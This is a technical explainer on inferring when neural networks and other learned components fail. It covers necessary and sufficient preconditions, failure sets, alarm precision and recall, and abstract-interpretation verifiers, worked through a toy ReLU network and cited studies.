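# Inferring the input conditions under which a learned component will fail

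## What does it mean to infer when a learned component will fail?

A learned component is a trained model, such as a neural network, used alone or as part of a larger system. It learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by engineers, and on some inputs its output is wrong or unsafe. Accuracy on a test set measures how often this happens but does not identify those inputs in advance. Inferring a failure condition means deriving, from the trained model and sometimes its test results, a checkable description of inputs that guarantees or signals failure. The work comes from two fields that seldom use the same terms. Program verification provides methods for proving statements about all inputs in a region, while in machine learning "failure prediction" usually means ranking a model's outputs by how likely they are to be wrong.

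In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two chest X-ray classifiers on images from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then ran them on images from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each classifier flags a finding when its score passes a threshold, which the researchers had tuned on NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and the site. The classifiers also missed findings. At Stanford, one of them caught 0.8% of edema cases, compared with 42.4% at the NIH. The researchers could count the errors at the new sites because radiologists had labelled the test images. A hospital using a classifier routinely has no such labels, so it needs another way to tell which flags to distrust.

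Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024), in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, describe the same gap with a much smaller model, a network that predicts diabetes from eight features of a patient with 77% accuracy. Someone who receives a single prediction cannot tell whether it is one of the 77% that are correct. They aim to take a trained model and a new, unlabelled input and return a verdict of correct, incorrect or uncertain. More generally, the task is to find a checkable condition on inputs that separates a given trained model's failures from its successes.

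### Specifications and failure sets

Failure presupposes a standard. A specification is an explicit statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, and verification researchers usually write it in two parts. The precondition is a condition on the input, checked before the component runs; the postcondition is a condition that the output must meet. Albarghouthi's textbook, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), sets them around a call to the network:

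{ precondition } r ← f(x) { postcondition }

For every x that meets the precondition, the output r = f(x) has to meet the postcondition.

The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, shows what a written specification looks like. Its network for aircraft collision avoidance takes five measurements, including the distance and relative speed of an intruding aircraft, and returns one of five advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the collision avoidance software formulated nine properties for the network, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025). Under the third, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. The benchmark expresses this property as intervals on the five measurements and a constraint on the output.

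A verifier is a program that takes a network with such a property and either proves the property or finds a counterexample, an input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition. A single counterexample gives much less information than a failure condition because it doesn't show which other inputs fail. In the textbook's toy example, the "network" adds 1 to its input x, the precondition is x ≤ 0.1, and the postcondition is r ≤ 1, where r is the output. The input 0.1 gives 1.1, so the property is false. The inputs that fail are all those with 0 < x ≤ 0.1, but finding that range takes further work after the counterexample is found.

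That complete answer is the failure set, which contains all inputs in the domain for which the output breaks the postcondition. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that a function maps into it, so the failure set is the preimage of the unacceptable outputs. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driving controller, where the preimage of the action "drive left" is the set of car positions at which the network takes that action. The X-ray classifier also has a failure set, but nobody can write its postcondition as a formula over the output, because a flag is right only if the patient has the disease.

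The idea of inferring conditions on inputs comes from ordinary programs. The textbook's notation follows a logic that Hoare published in 1969 for proving programs correct, and Dijkstra's weakest precondition made it possible to calculate the left-hand side, the precondition. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (2025) defines the weakest precondition as the most general condition that, if true before the program runs, guarantees the postcondition afterwards, provided the program terminates. Under a method called Design by Contract, programmers are supposed to write preconditions themselves. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2013) observed in *Automatic Inference of Necessary Preconditions* that few write enough of them to prove their code correct, so their tool derived preconditions by moving checks from inside the code back to its entry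 point. From about 2019 researchers applied the idea to neural networks. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, inferred preconditions from which neurons are active, a pattern they liken to the path an execution takes through a program. Ahmed and colleagues later wrote weakest-precondition rules for network layers. Loops make weakest preconditions undecidable, but feed-forward networks have no loops, so the obstacle for them is size.

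### A network small enough to solve by hand

Much of this work concerns ReLU networks, which pass numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies relu(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. A neuron is on if its output is positive and off if its output is zero. Once the on/off state of every neuron is fixed, each relu is either zero or the identity, so the whole network reduces to one linear function. Gopinath and colleagues prove that the inputs that produce the same on/off states form a convex region with flat sides. A ReLU network therefore divides its input space into such regions and is linear on each one.

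The example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x1, x2) = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1)

Its domain is the unit square, where x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, and its specification requires the output to be at most 0.5. The first neuron outputs x1 − x2 when x1 is larger and 0 otherwise, and the second outputs x2 − x1 when x2 is larger and 0 otherwise, so f(x1, x2) = |x1 − x2|. The input (0.9, 0.2) gives 0.7 and fails, while (0.6, 0.4) gives 0.2 and is acceptable.

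So an input fails exactly when x1 − x2 > 0.5 or x2 − x1 > 0.5. With x1 drawn to the right and x2 upwards, the first inequality holds in a triangle at the lower right corner of the square, with vertices (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.5). Its area is ½ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The second inequality holds in a triangle of the same size at the upper left, with vertices (0, 0.5), (0, 1) and (0.5, 1). Together the triangles cover 0.25, a quarter of the square. The weakest precondition for the requirement is the diagonal band between them.

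For a network of realistic size, nobody can compute a preimage (the set of inputs that produce a given kind of output) by hand, and a computer can't compute it exactly. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and Zhang and colleagues give this growth as the reason exact preimages are intractable at scale. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) classify the problem as #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

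Researchers therefore settle for approximations with a known direction of error. An under-approximation lies wholly inside the true set, and an over-approximation contains all of it. In the example, every input in the small square where x1 > 0.75 and x2 < 0.25 fails, because x1 − x2 is more than 0.5 there. This square and its mirror image at the upper left form an under-approximation with a total area of 0.125, half that of the failure set. x1 and x2 can differ by more than 0.5 only if one is above 0.5 and the other is below it. The inputs that meet this looser condition form an over-approximation, made up of two larger squares with a total area of 0.5. It contains every failure and an equal area of harmless inputs. Membership in an under-approximation of the failure set is sufficient for failure, while membership in an over-approximation is necessary for it. Many tools approximate the set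 of acceptable inputs instead, which reverses the direction of error. If a region lies wholly inside the acceptable set, the rest of the domain contains every failure.

### Proof and signal

A method can prove that every input in a region fails. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) aims to do this for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network err. Its method combines an algorithm that generates adversarial examples with a verifier to produce a large connected region in which every input is provably adversarial. Verifiers are usually used to prove the opposite, that no input in a region fails. Both proofs are short for the example network. Every input in the small square at the lower right fails, as just shown, and no input with both coordinates at most 0.5 can fail, because two such numbers never differ by more than 0.5.

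With both kinds of proof, we can measure a failure set. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) gives an algorithm that uses a verifier to check whether a region contains any violations and whether it contains any safe inputs. If the region contains only one kind, the algorithm records it as safe or unsafe. If it contains both, the algorithm splits it and checks each part. Boxes that straddle a slanted boundary between safe and unsafe inputs stay mixed however small they get, but the splitting must end if the inputs lie on a finite grid. The violation rate is the unsafe volume divided by the total volume, which is 0.25 for the example network. The paper also treats this rate as the probability of violating the property, which requires inputs to be spread evenly over the domain. If x1 and x2 come from two sensors that measure nearly the same thing, most inputs lie close to the diagonal, and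 the example network may almost never fail even though a quarter of its input square is unsafe.

A statistical signal is a weaker result. It marks inputs on which failure is more likely than usual, but it can miss failures and mark inputs that the component handles correctly. In the X-ray study, the margin, which is the distance between the classifier's score and its threshold, was the best signal in most comparisons. For one of the two models, keeping only the half of the flags with the largest margin cut the share of wrong flags in Hanoi from 56.6% to 42.1%.

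How a signal relates to errors can also change from one dataset to another. Chapagai and colleagues fitted an error detector at the NIH and tested an added measure of how strongly the classifier's explanatory heatmap concentrates on the chest. At the NIH, more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors when the other signals were held fixed. In Hanoi, they went with correct flags, and adding the measure made the transferred detector worse for the convolutional network. A proof about f does not depend on which hospital the data come from, because it covers every input in its region. But the proof is only as good as its specification, and it applies to a mathematical description of the network that may not match the network itself. For example, Cordeiro and colleagues note that verification may use real numbers where training uses floating-point arithmetic.

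Some methods give statistical guarantees, which are weaker than a formal proof but stronger than a bare signal because they come with a stated error and a stated confidence. For example, if 1,000 inputs drawn at random from a region all fail, we can say with 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of the inputs in that region fail, under the distribution that supplied the sample. Marzari and colleagues build on this reasoning. They use an ensemble of randomised decision trees to propose regions in which a chosen output property holds, then refine the regions by further sampling. Their guarantees cover the share of inputs in the regions that have the property, and how much of the true set the regions cover. Where a formal proof would take too much computation, Gopinath and colleagues suggest requiring only that the share of inputs with the predicted behaviour, among those meeting the inferred condition,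 exceeds some threshold. Statistical guarantees like these allow for some exceptions, so a single failure inside a "safe" region does not contradict them.

### A region or a score

The two traditions also differ in the form of their answer. A condition such as "x1 > 0.75 and x2 < 0.25" describes a region of inputs. A person can read the condition, compute the region's area and test an input with two comparisons, without running the network. Machine learning researchers more often produce a score for each input. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a function s(x) measures confidence and the system accepts the prediction if s(x) reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. Such a score can drive a runtime monitor, a check that runs beside the deployed component and raises an alarm.

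The standard score for classifiers is the highest class probability in the model's output. It reduces everything the network has computed about an input to one number, and Shin and Kim analyze what this loses. One of their image models represents each picture by 768 numbers just before the final layer. Around any given picture, small changes along 767 of the 768 directions leave the score the same to a first approximation, so an error and a correct prediction can have the same score. A threshold on a score defines a set of inputs, those that score below it, but that set usually has no description simpler than the scoring function itself, and one has to run the model to find out whether an input belongs to it.

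For the example network, we can catch a failure on any single input by running f and rejecting outputs above 0.5. But this requires running the component first, and it gives no information about future inputs. A failure condition covers those inputs too, so a designer who knows the two triangles, and whose sensors never report values more than 0.3 apart, can conclude before deployment that the component will meet its specification. The same output check is not possible for the X-ray classifier, because its output alone does not establish whether the patient has the disease.

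## Should a failure condition be necessary, sufficient or both?

The example network fails exactly when x1 and x2 differ by more than 0.5, so this condition is both necessary and sufficient for failure. On a larger network, a tool usually returns a set that is too small or too large, and someone has to decide which error is more acceptable. Cousot and colleagues faced this choice for ordinary programs in 2013. While most earlier work had inferred conditions that guarantee correctness, they argued for conditions that exclude only inputs on which the program is certain to fail, partly because of feedback from their users.

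### Good runs and bad runs

A run is one execution of a program from a start state s. A state can have several runs if the program makes random choices or depends on something outside the program. Cousot and colleagues write E(s) for the runs from s that end in an error and T(s) for those that end without one. They set aside runs that never end, so every start state has at least one run in E(s) or T(s).

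A precondition is sufficient for correctness if no state that meets it has a bad run. The most permissive condition of this kind, the weakest sufficient precondition, accepts s exactly when

E(s) = ∅

A precondition is necessary for correctness if breaking it makes an error certain, which means that it may reject only states without a single good run. The strictest condition of this kind, the strongest necessary precondition, accepts s exactly when

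T(s) ≠ ∅ or E(s) = ∅

If every run ends, the second half is redundant, because a state without bad runs must have a good one. Both preconditions accept a state whose runs are all good and reject a state whose runs are all bad. They differ only on states with both good and bad runs, which the sufficient precondition rejects and the necessary one accepts.

The paper's example is a procedure that updates an array one element at a time. After each update, it calls a function that unpredictably returns true or false, and it stops if the result is true. The loop allows one step too many, a common mistake, so a run that never gets "true" goes past the last element and crashes. With three elements, the procedure crashes if the function returns false three times and works otherwise. The procedure can therefore either succeed or crash on any non-empty array, but it always crashes on an empty one because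 the first access fails.

No array guarantees success, so the weakest sufficient precondition is "false", which forbids every call. The strongest necessary precondition is "the array is not empty", which forbids only the input that is certain to fail and allows the arrays that might succeed. "False" is useless to a programmer who wants to call the procedure, but the maintainer learns from it that no caller can be sure of avoiding the bug.

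### What the programmers complained about

The team built its inference into cccheck, a checker for Microsoft's .NET languages that warns about every operation it cannot prove safe. They wanted the checker to suggest preconditions that users could paste into their code, and an early version suggested sufficient ones. If a value had not changed between the start of a method and the point where the method used it, the tool copied the check to the start. The users were professional programmers with no background in formal methods, and several filed bug reports calling such suggestions wrong.

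The slides by Cousot and colleagues give a small example of this. A method takes a number x and an array a, and returns the length of a if x is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. The precondition "a exists" is sufficient, but it rules out a call with x = −5 and no array, which works because the method never reads the array when x is negative.

This method makes no random choices, so its weakest sufficient precondition, "x is negative or a exists", is also its strongest necessary one. A user would have had no reason to object to that condition. The suggestion was too strong because the tool had ignored the branch. The complaints are therefore evidence against crude sufficient preconditions, but little evidence about exact ones. They are also only a handful of bug reports, not a controlled comparison.

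A better argument from Cousot and colleagues is that an automatic tool will mostly produce crude conditions. Exact weakest preconditions generally can't be computed for programs with loops, so the tool has to approximate. An approximation that must remain sufficient can err only by rejecting good runs, while one that must remain necessary can err only by accepting bad ones. One of their examples searches an array for the number 3 and never checks whether it has reached the end. After one step of the loop, an analysis can require that the array is not empty. After two steps, it can add that there must be a second element unless the first is 3. No fixed number of steps is enough to derive the exact condition, that the array contains a 3. But each intermediate condition is already necessary, so the tool can stop whenever it runs out of time and will still never block a good call.

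They tested the method on four core .NET libraries, which had no written preconditions, and on the Facebook software development kit for C#, which had almost complete ones. Their conditional-path analysis, which takes account of the branches between the start of a method and the check, produced the following results. In the .NET libraries, 20,430 methods had at least one warning, and the analysis inferred a necessary precondition for 63.6% of them. For 26.9% of the 20,430, the inferred preconditions were also sufficient, meaning that the checker gave no warnings for the method when it ran again with them in place. This was 42% of the .NET methods that received a precondition. Of the 319 Facebook methods with warnings, 68.3% received a necessary precondition, and 49.5% received preconditions that were also sufficient.

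When a warning disappears, callers must now meet the precondition, and the checker warns about any caller it cannot prove does so. Conditions that rule out only inputs certain to cause a failure also make reliable bug reports. In the main .NET library, the team found 129 new bugs this way, with one false positive, which they traced to how the checker handles exceptions.

### From correctness to failure

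Anyone who wants to predict failures has to turn these conditions round, and the words "necessary" and "sufficient" then change places.

| Precondition for correctness | Breaking it is | Mistake it can make | In the example network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient: every input that meets it succeeds | necessary for failure | blocks good inputs | x1 and x2 are both at most 0.5 or both at least 0.5 |
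| Necessary: every input that succeeds meets it | sufficient for failure | lets failures through | the input lies outside the two small corner squares |
| Necessary and sufficient | necessary and sufficient for failure | none | x1 and x2 differ by at most 0.5 |

The small corner squares are the region where x1 > 0.75 and x2 < 0.25, and its mirror image. The input (0.6, 0.4) breaks the sufficient precondition, because its coordinates lie on different sides of 0.5, yet its output of 0.2 is acceptable. The input (0.7, 0.1) meets the necessary precondition, because 0.7 is less than 0.75, yet its output of 0.6 is a failure. Only an input that breaks the necessary precondition, such as (0.9, 0.2), is certain to fail.

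*Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (Ascari, Bruni and colleagues, 2023) proves the general rule behind the table, that a necessary precondition for a postcondition is the negation of a sufficient precondition for the opposite postcondition. For the example network, a tool that can find regions where the output is always at most 0.5 can therefore also look for regions where it is always above 0.5. The inputs outside those regions then form a necessary precondition for correctness.

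### When the two ideals coincide

A feed-forward network with fixed weights and no random draws always finishes and has only one run for each input. If the postcondition classifies every output as acceptable or unacceptable, that run belongs to either E(s) or T(s), so exactly one of the two sets is empty. The weakest sufficient precondition and the strongest necessary precondition therefore accept the same inputs, and the inputs they reject are the failure set.

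The same result holds for the logics used to prove such conditions. In Hoare's logic, the statement {P} r {Q} means that every run of program r that starts in P ends in Q if it terminates. In Sufficient Incorrectness Logic (SIL), the corresponding statement means that every state in P has at least one run that ends in Q. SIL is designed to find the sources of errors, so Q normally describes error states. Ascari and colleagues show that the two statements are equivalent for deterministic programs that always terminate. In a deterministic program, each starting state has only one run, so the SIL statement implies Hoare's. If the program always terminates, every state in P has a run that ends, and by Hoare's statement it ends in Q, so Hoare's statement implies the SIL one.

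This equivalence is convenient for learned components because a verifier for ordinary safety properties needs only the negated postcondition to prove that a region fails. But the equivalence does not make the failure set easier to compute.

### How the gap returns

The most common cause of a gap is approximation. Suppose a tool can describe the example network's failures only with boxes from a four-by-four grid on the unit square. The failure set has an area of 0.25, but the boxes wholly inside it cover 0.125 and the boxes that touch it cover 0.375. On a grid with n steps per side, for even n, the difference between these two areas is 1/n, so it falls to 0.01 with a hundred steps. This kind of gap shrinks with more computation, although the number of boxes grows quickly when a network has more than two inputs.

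Random choices create a gap between necessary and sufficient conditions that more computation cannot close. The running example in *Revealing Sources of (Memory) Errors via Backward Analysis* (Ascari, Bruni and colleagues, 2025) is a program that picks x at random. If x is 1 and the input y is at most 100, the program ends with y = 91, and otherwise it leaves y alone. If ending with y = 91 is the error, an input of 91 always fails, an input above 100 never does, and any other input sometimes fails. The weakest sufficient precondition for correctness is y > 100 and the strongest necessary one is y ≠ 91, so they differ on every input up to 100 except 91. A learned component that samples its output, as language models usually do, also has inputs on which it sometimes fails.

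SIL gives "y is at most 100" as a source of the error because every such input has at least one failing run. This condition is sufficient for possible failure but not for certain failure. Incorrectness Logic (O'Hearn, 2020) guarantees only that each error state described is reachable from some input in P. It can therefore prove that the bug exists even when P covers every input, including y = 101, where the program cannot fail. Such a proof does not show which inputs can trigger the bug. *U-Turn* (Ascari, Bruni and Gori, 2025) combines the two logics so that one analysis finds both the reachable errors and their causes.

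Hidden state works the same way as a random choice. Suppose a drifting sensor adds an unknown amount h, between 0 and 0.2, to the output of the example network. For a known h, the component is deterministic and its failure set is exact. But a check on x1 and x2 alone cannot use h, so it must test either whether the input fails for every h or whether it fails for some h. An input fails for every h if its coordinates differ by more than 0.5, which is true on 25% of the square, and for some h if they differ by more than 0.3, which is true on 49%. On the remaining 24%, the outcome depends on the drift. Measuring h would settle the outcome there, which a finer grid could not do.

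*LOUD* (Park, Peng and D'Antoni, 2025) uses this division into visible and hidden variables to treat both questions in one framework. In one example, several processes are arranged in a circle, and each must take one shared resource on its left and another on its right before it can continue. The visible variables record which side each process tries first, and the hidden variable is the order in which the processes act. If all the processes try the same side first, at least one order leads to deadlock, where none can continue, but no order does if the first two processes try different sides first.

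Noisy labels make the postcondition unreliable. When two radiologists disagree about an X-ray, the same classifier output is a success according to one and a failure according to the other. Agreement would not always solve this problem, because two patients can have nearly identical images when only one has the disease. No condition on the image alone can then separate the classifier's failures from its successes, however much computation is used to find it.

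### Precision and recall as degrees of sufficiency and necessity

Most alarms for learned components are neither strictly necessary nor strictly sufficient for failure, so we need a measure of how close they come. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, propose one for a related problem, that of explaining why a model gave a certain output. They measure how sufficient a factor c is for an outcome y by the probability of y given c, and how necessary it is by the probability of c given y. They compare these quantities to precision and recall. With an alarm as the factor and a failure as the outcome, the definitions become

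precision = P(failure | alarm)

recall = P(alarm | failure)

An alarm with precision 1 is sufficient for failure, and an alarm with recall 1 is necessary for it, apart from inputs with probability zero. In the example network, an alarm that covers only the lower right triangle has precision 1. For uniform inputs its recall is 0.5, because half of the failures lie in the other triangle. An alarm on the two small corner squares has the same precision and recall. An alarm on the two larger squares, where one coordinate is above 0.5 and the other below, has recall 1 and precision 0.5.

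A proof fixes either precision or recall at 1 for every distribution of inputs, while the other varies with the distribution. If x1 is usually larger than x2, so that 90% of the failures fall in the lower right triangle, the recall of the triangle alarm rises to 0.9 and its precision stays at 1. If the two inputs nearly always agree, the precision of the larger squares may fall close to 0, but they still catch every failure. When an alarm is learned from data, both its precision and its recall can vary with the distribution.

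The table's reversal also stops working once "always" becomes "usually". In logic, "every alarm is a failure" means the same as "every success is free of alarms", but Watson and colleagues point out that this rule, contraposition, does not hold for probabilities. Suppose that a component fails on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and that 99% of the 9,000 inputs in a "safe" region succeed. Being in the region is nearly sufficient for success, yet an alarm on the other 1,000 inputs catches only 10 of the 100 failures, because the other 90 are inside the region. The alarm's precision is 1%, the same as the component's overall failure rate, so the region carries no information about failure.

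Raising precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. Watson and colleagues describe this trade-off for sets of factors that must pass a threshold for sufficiency. A higher threshold excludes more factors, and those that remain account for fewer of the outcomes. The same trade-off applies to an alarm made up of several rules. In the example network, if each rule must be right at least 90% of the time, the small squares pass and the larger ones do not, which gives a recall of 0.5. Lowering the requirement to 50% admits the larger squares, which raises recall to 1 but lowers precision to 0.5.

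Label errors distort both measurements, and can distort one much more than the other. For example, if a component fails on 100 of 10,000 inputs and a random 5% of the test labels are wrong, about 95 of the true failures keep the label "failure", and about 495 of the 9,900 successes wrongly receive it. A perfect alarm, which flags all 100 true failures and nothing else, catches only 95 of these 590 apparent failures. Its measured precision is therefore 95%, but its measured recall is only 16%.

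### Blocking good inputs or missing failures

Suppose the example network receives 1,000 inputs spread evenly over the unit square. An alarm on the small squares stops 125 inputs, all of which would have caused failures, and misses another 125 failures. An alarm on the larger squares misses no failures, but 250 of the 500 inputs it stops are good. Switching to the larger squares therefore prevents 125 more failures but blocks 250 good inputs. The switch is worthwhile if a failure does more than twice as much harm as blocking a good input.

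Real components often fail much less frequently, so an alarm with full recall blocks more good inputs for each failure it catches. If a component fails on one input in 10,000, an alarm that catches every failure and also stops 1% of the good inputs blocks about 100 good inputs per failure. That may be acceptable if a radiologist then reads the image or a vehicle slows down briefly, but hardly if the system has no fallback and a blocked input means that a patient gets no result.

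The case for necessary preconditions in ordinary programs carries over only partly to learned components. When cccheck infers a necessary precondition that it cannot show to be sufficient, it keeps the original warning, so the programmer still sees the remaining risk. A runtime monitor that uses the same kind of condition lets the undecided inputs through, and a failure among them reaches the user without a warning. But if a monitor often stops good inputs, users may ignore it or switch it off, much as happened with the early version of cccheck.

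A method that misses some failures can still be useful for finding bugs if other checks deal with what it misses. Static analysers at Meta work backwards from a security error to the inputs that can cause it, and raise an alert if an attacker controls one of them. According to Ascari and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, these tools find more than half of the security bugs in the company's apps. For this use, one failing run is enough to report an input, because an attacker can retry the input until it fails.

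### The case for three verdicts

Many systems can use both kinds of condition. An input inside an under-approximation of the failure set gets the verdict "fails", an input outside an over-approximation gets "safe", and everything else is undecided. With the grid of four steps per side, the verdict for the example network is "fails" on 12.5% of the square, "safe" on 62.5% and undecided on 25%. Half of the undecided inputs fail, twice the rate for the whole square, so an undecided verdict is also a reason for caution. Ahmed and colleagues use a similar set of verdicts (correct, incorrect and uncertain), but without proof.

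Cousot and colleagues in effect report three outcomes as well. The checker reports a definite error if a call breaks a necessary precondition, drops a warning if the precondition is also sufficient, and otherwise keeps it. The kept warnings were the largest group. Of the .NET methods that initially had warnings, 73% still had at least one after the inference. Park and colleagues go furthest in asking for both bounds. Their tool looks for the tightest over-approximation and under-approximation that can be expressed in a language the user chooses for the conditions. It is sound only for programs whose inputs, loops and recursion are bounded.

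A tool can avoid ever being wrong by answering "undecided" for every input, so a report with three verdicts is informative only if it also gives the share of inputs that received each one, measured on the inputs that the component will meet in use. Recording why an input is undecided also helps. If the bounds are loose, a slower analysis may decide the verdict. If the component draws random numbers, repeated runs can estimate how often it fails on that input. If the outcome depends on hidden state, the remedy is another sensor.

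## What can abstract interpretation prove about where a network fails?

The verdicts "fails" and "safe" each require a proof that covers every input in a region, and testing can cover only some of them. Abstract interpretation covers the whole region in one run by computing with simple shapes that contain all possible values. A tool encloses the input region in a shape, computes a shape that contains every possible output of each layer in turn, and compares the final shape with the postcondition.

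Researchers call a family of shapes an abstract domain, and the rule for pushing a shape through one operation an abstract transformer. The whole proof rests on one requirement for these rules, which Gomber, Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation*, write as

op(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(op#(a))

Here a is a shape, γ(a) is the set of points inside it, op is the operation and op# is its transformer. A transformer that meets this requirement is sound, which means the new shape contains every result that the operation can produce from a point in the old one. If every transformer is sound, the final shape contains every output that the network can produce on the region. It may also contain outputs that the network never produces. A more precise transformer adds fewer of them.

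### Intervals

The simplest domain keeps a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. To find the largest value of a weighted sum, the tool takes the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the smallest value. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

On the unit square, x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 both lie in [−1, 1]. After the ReLUs, both neurons lie in [0, 1], so their sum, the output of the example network, lies in [0, 2]. This interval contains the limit of 0.5, so the result doesn't establish whether any input violates the limit. The interval is also twice as wide as the true range, [0, 1]. The first neuron reaches 1 only at the lower right corner and the second only at the upper left, but the intervals don't record where each maximum occurs, so the upper bound of 2 comes from adding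 two maxima that never occur together.

Smaller boxes give better results. The table shows the bounds for a four-by-four grid, with the boxes grouped by their distance from the diagonal.

| Position of the box | Number of boxes | Bounds on f | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the diagonal | 4 | [0, 0.5] | safe |
| One step away | 6 | [0, 0.5] | safe |
| Two steps away | 4 | [0.25, 0.75] | undecided |
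| Three steps away, in a corner | 2 | [0.5, 1] | fails, except at one point |

The exception in the lower right box is its inner corner, (0.75, 0.25), where the output is exactly 0.5 and therefore acceptable. If the box starts at x1 = 0.76 instead, the lower bound rises to 0.51 and the proof covers the whole box.

### Shapes that relate neurons to each other

Zonotopes keep the fact that the second neuron's input is always the negative of the first's, which intervals lose. In a zonotope, each value is a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that range over [−1, 1]. With x1 = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5e₂, the first neuron receives z1 = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ and the second receives z2 = −0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂, which add up to zero. A ReLU whose input can be negative or positive would bend the shape, so the transformer covers the bend with a slanted strip and adds a new unknown for the strip's width.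 For an input in [−1, 1], this gives relu(z) = 0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25e, where e is the new unknown. When the tool adds the two neurons' outputs, z1 and z2 cancel, which leaves 0.5 + 0.25e₃ + 0.25e₄, where e₃ and e₄ are the new unknowns for the two neurons. This lies in [0, 1], the sum's exact range.

Gehr and colleagues used zonotopes in AI2, a 2018 analyser that could prove properties of convolutional networks. DeepZ extended zonotopes to more activation functions. DeepPoly and CROWN, which date from the same period, use linear relaxation, which replaces a nonlinear function by one linear function below it and one above it. For a ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the two lines are

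αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1, and a later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes to tighten the final bound. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the ReLU is linear on the whole interval and needs no relaxation.

Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified but Private* how CROWN combines these lines. To find an upper bound on the output, CROWN starts from the formula for the last layer and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. It then replaces each neuron's input with its weighted sum over the previous layer. When only the network's inputs remain, it sets each one to whichever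 end of its range makes the bound largest. The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN first has to find these by running the same procedure for each hidden layer in turn.

For the example network, l = −1 and u = 1, so both upper lines are (z + 1)/2. Their sum is (z1 + z2)/2 + 1, which equals 1. For the lower bound, take slope 1 for the first neuron and slope 0 for the second. The result holds on the whole square:

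x1 − x2 ≤ f(x1, x2) ≤ 1

This lower bound can be as low as −1, which is weaker than the 0 that intervals gave, but it is much more useful as a function of the input. Wherever x1 − x2 is above 0.5, f is too, so every input in the lower right triangle fails. Swapping the two slopes proves the same for the upper left triangle. Together, the two linear bounds recover the exact failure set, which no finite number of boxes can do. Linear bounds are looser on deeper networks, and preimage algorithms exist largely to tighten them.

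Even relational shapes lose information when a tool handles one operation at a time. Gomber and colleagues give the example of a loop that starts with x = 30 and y = 10, then repeatedly adds y to x and doubles y. The difference x − y is always 20. An analyser that can express such differences still fails to prove this if it analyses the two assignments separately, even with the most precise transformer for each. The same problem arises in a network with many layers, because the analysis of each layer starts with the imprecision from the previous ones.

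### Why the usual answer is "safe" or "unknown"

If the output shape lies entirely inside the acceptable set, the tool has proved the region safe. If it does not, the approximation may be too coarse, as Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*. The interval [0, 2] includes 1.5, an unacceptable output that no input in the square produces, so an overlap with the unacceptable outputs does not show that any input fails.

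Verifiers try to show that a property is false by running the network on promising inputs to find a counterexample, but this only reveals failures at single points. To prove that a whole region fails, the tool has to check the same output shape against the negated postcondition, which for the example network means finding a lower bound above 0.5. A counterexample is a good place to start looking for such a region. The network outputs 0.7 at (0.9, 0.2), and intervals show that it outputs at least 0.52 for every input within 0.09 of that point in each coordinate. These inputs form a failure condition that covers about 3% of the square.

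The second comparison is harder for classifiers. Proving a region safe takes one bound per incorrect class, each showing that the correct class scores higher throughout the region. To prove that a whole region fails, it is enough to show that one particular incorrect class outscores the correct class everywhere in it. But different incorrect classes may do so in different parts of the region, and if no single class does so throughout, the tool has to divide the region first.

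Some verifiers already compute more than a single counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes developers' descriptions of two such tools. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, can construct the complete set of counterexample inputs when it runs its exact analysis. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, repeatedly tightens an enclosure around the unsafe inputs, which gives a necessary condition for failure.

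### Splitting the input space

Splitting an undecided region helps abstract interpretation because the shapes fit smaller regions more closely. The result is a map of the input space with some parts still undecided.

The tool can also split on the state of a neuron. In the example network, fixing the state of the first neuron also fixes the state of the second, so two cases are enough to decide the whole square. With n undecided neurons, there can be 2ⁿ cases. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits on inputs for small networks and on neurons for large ReLU networks.

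*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that produces such a map for a fairness property. The property requires that changing only a sensitive input, such as age, does not change the class the network predicts. Checking it requires comparing predictions across inputs, but doesn't require knowing the correct class for anyone.

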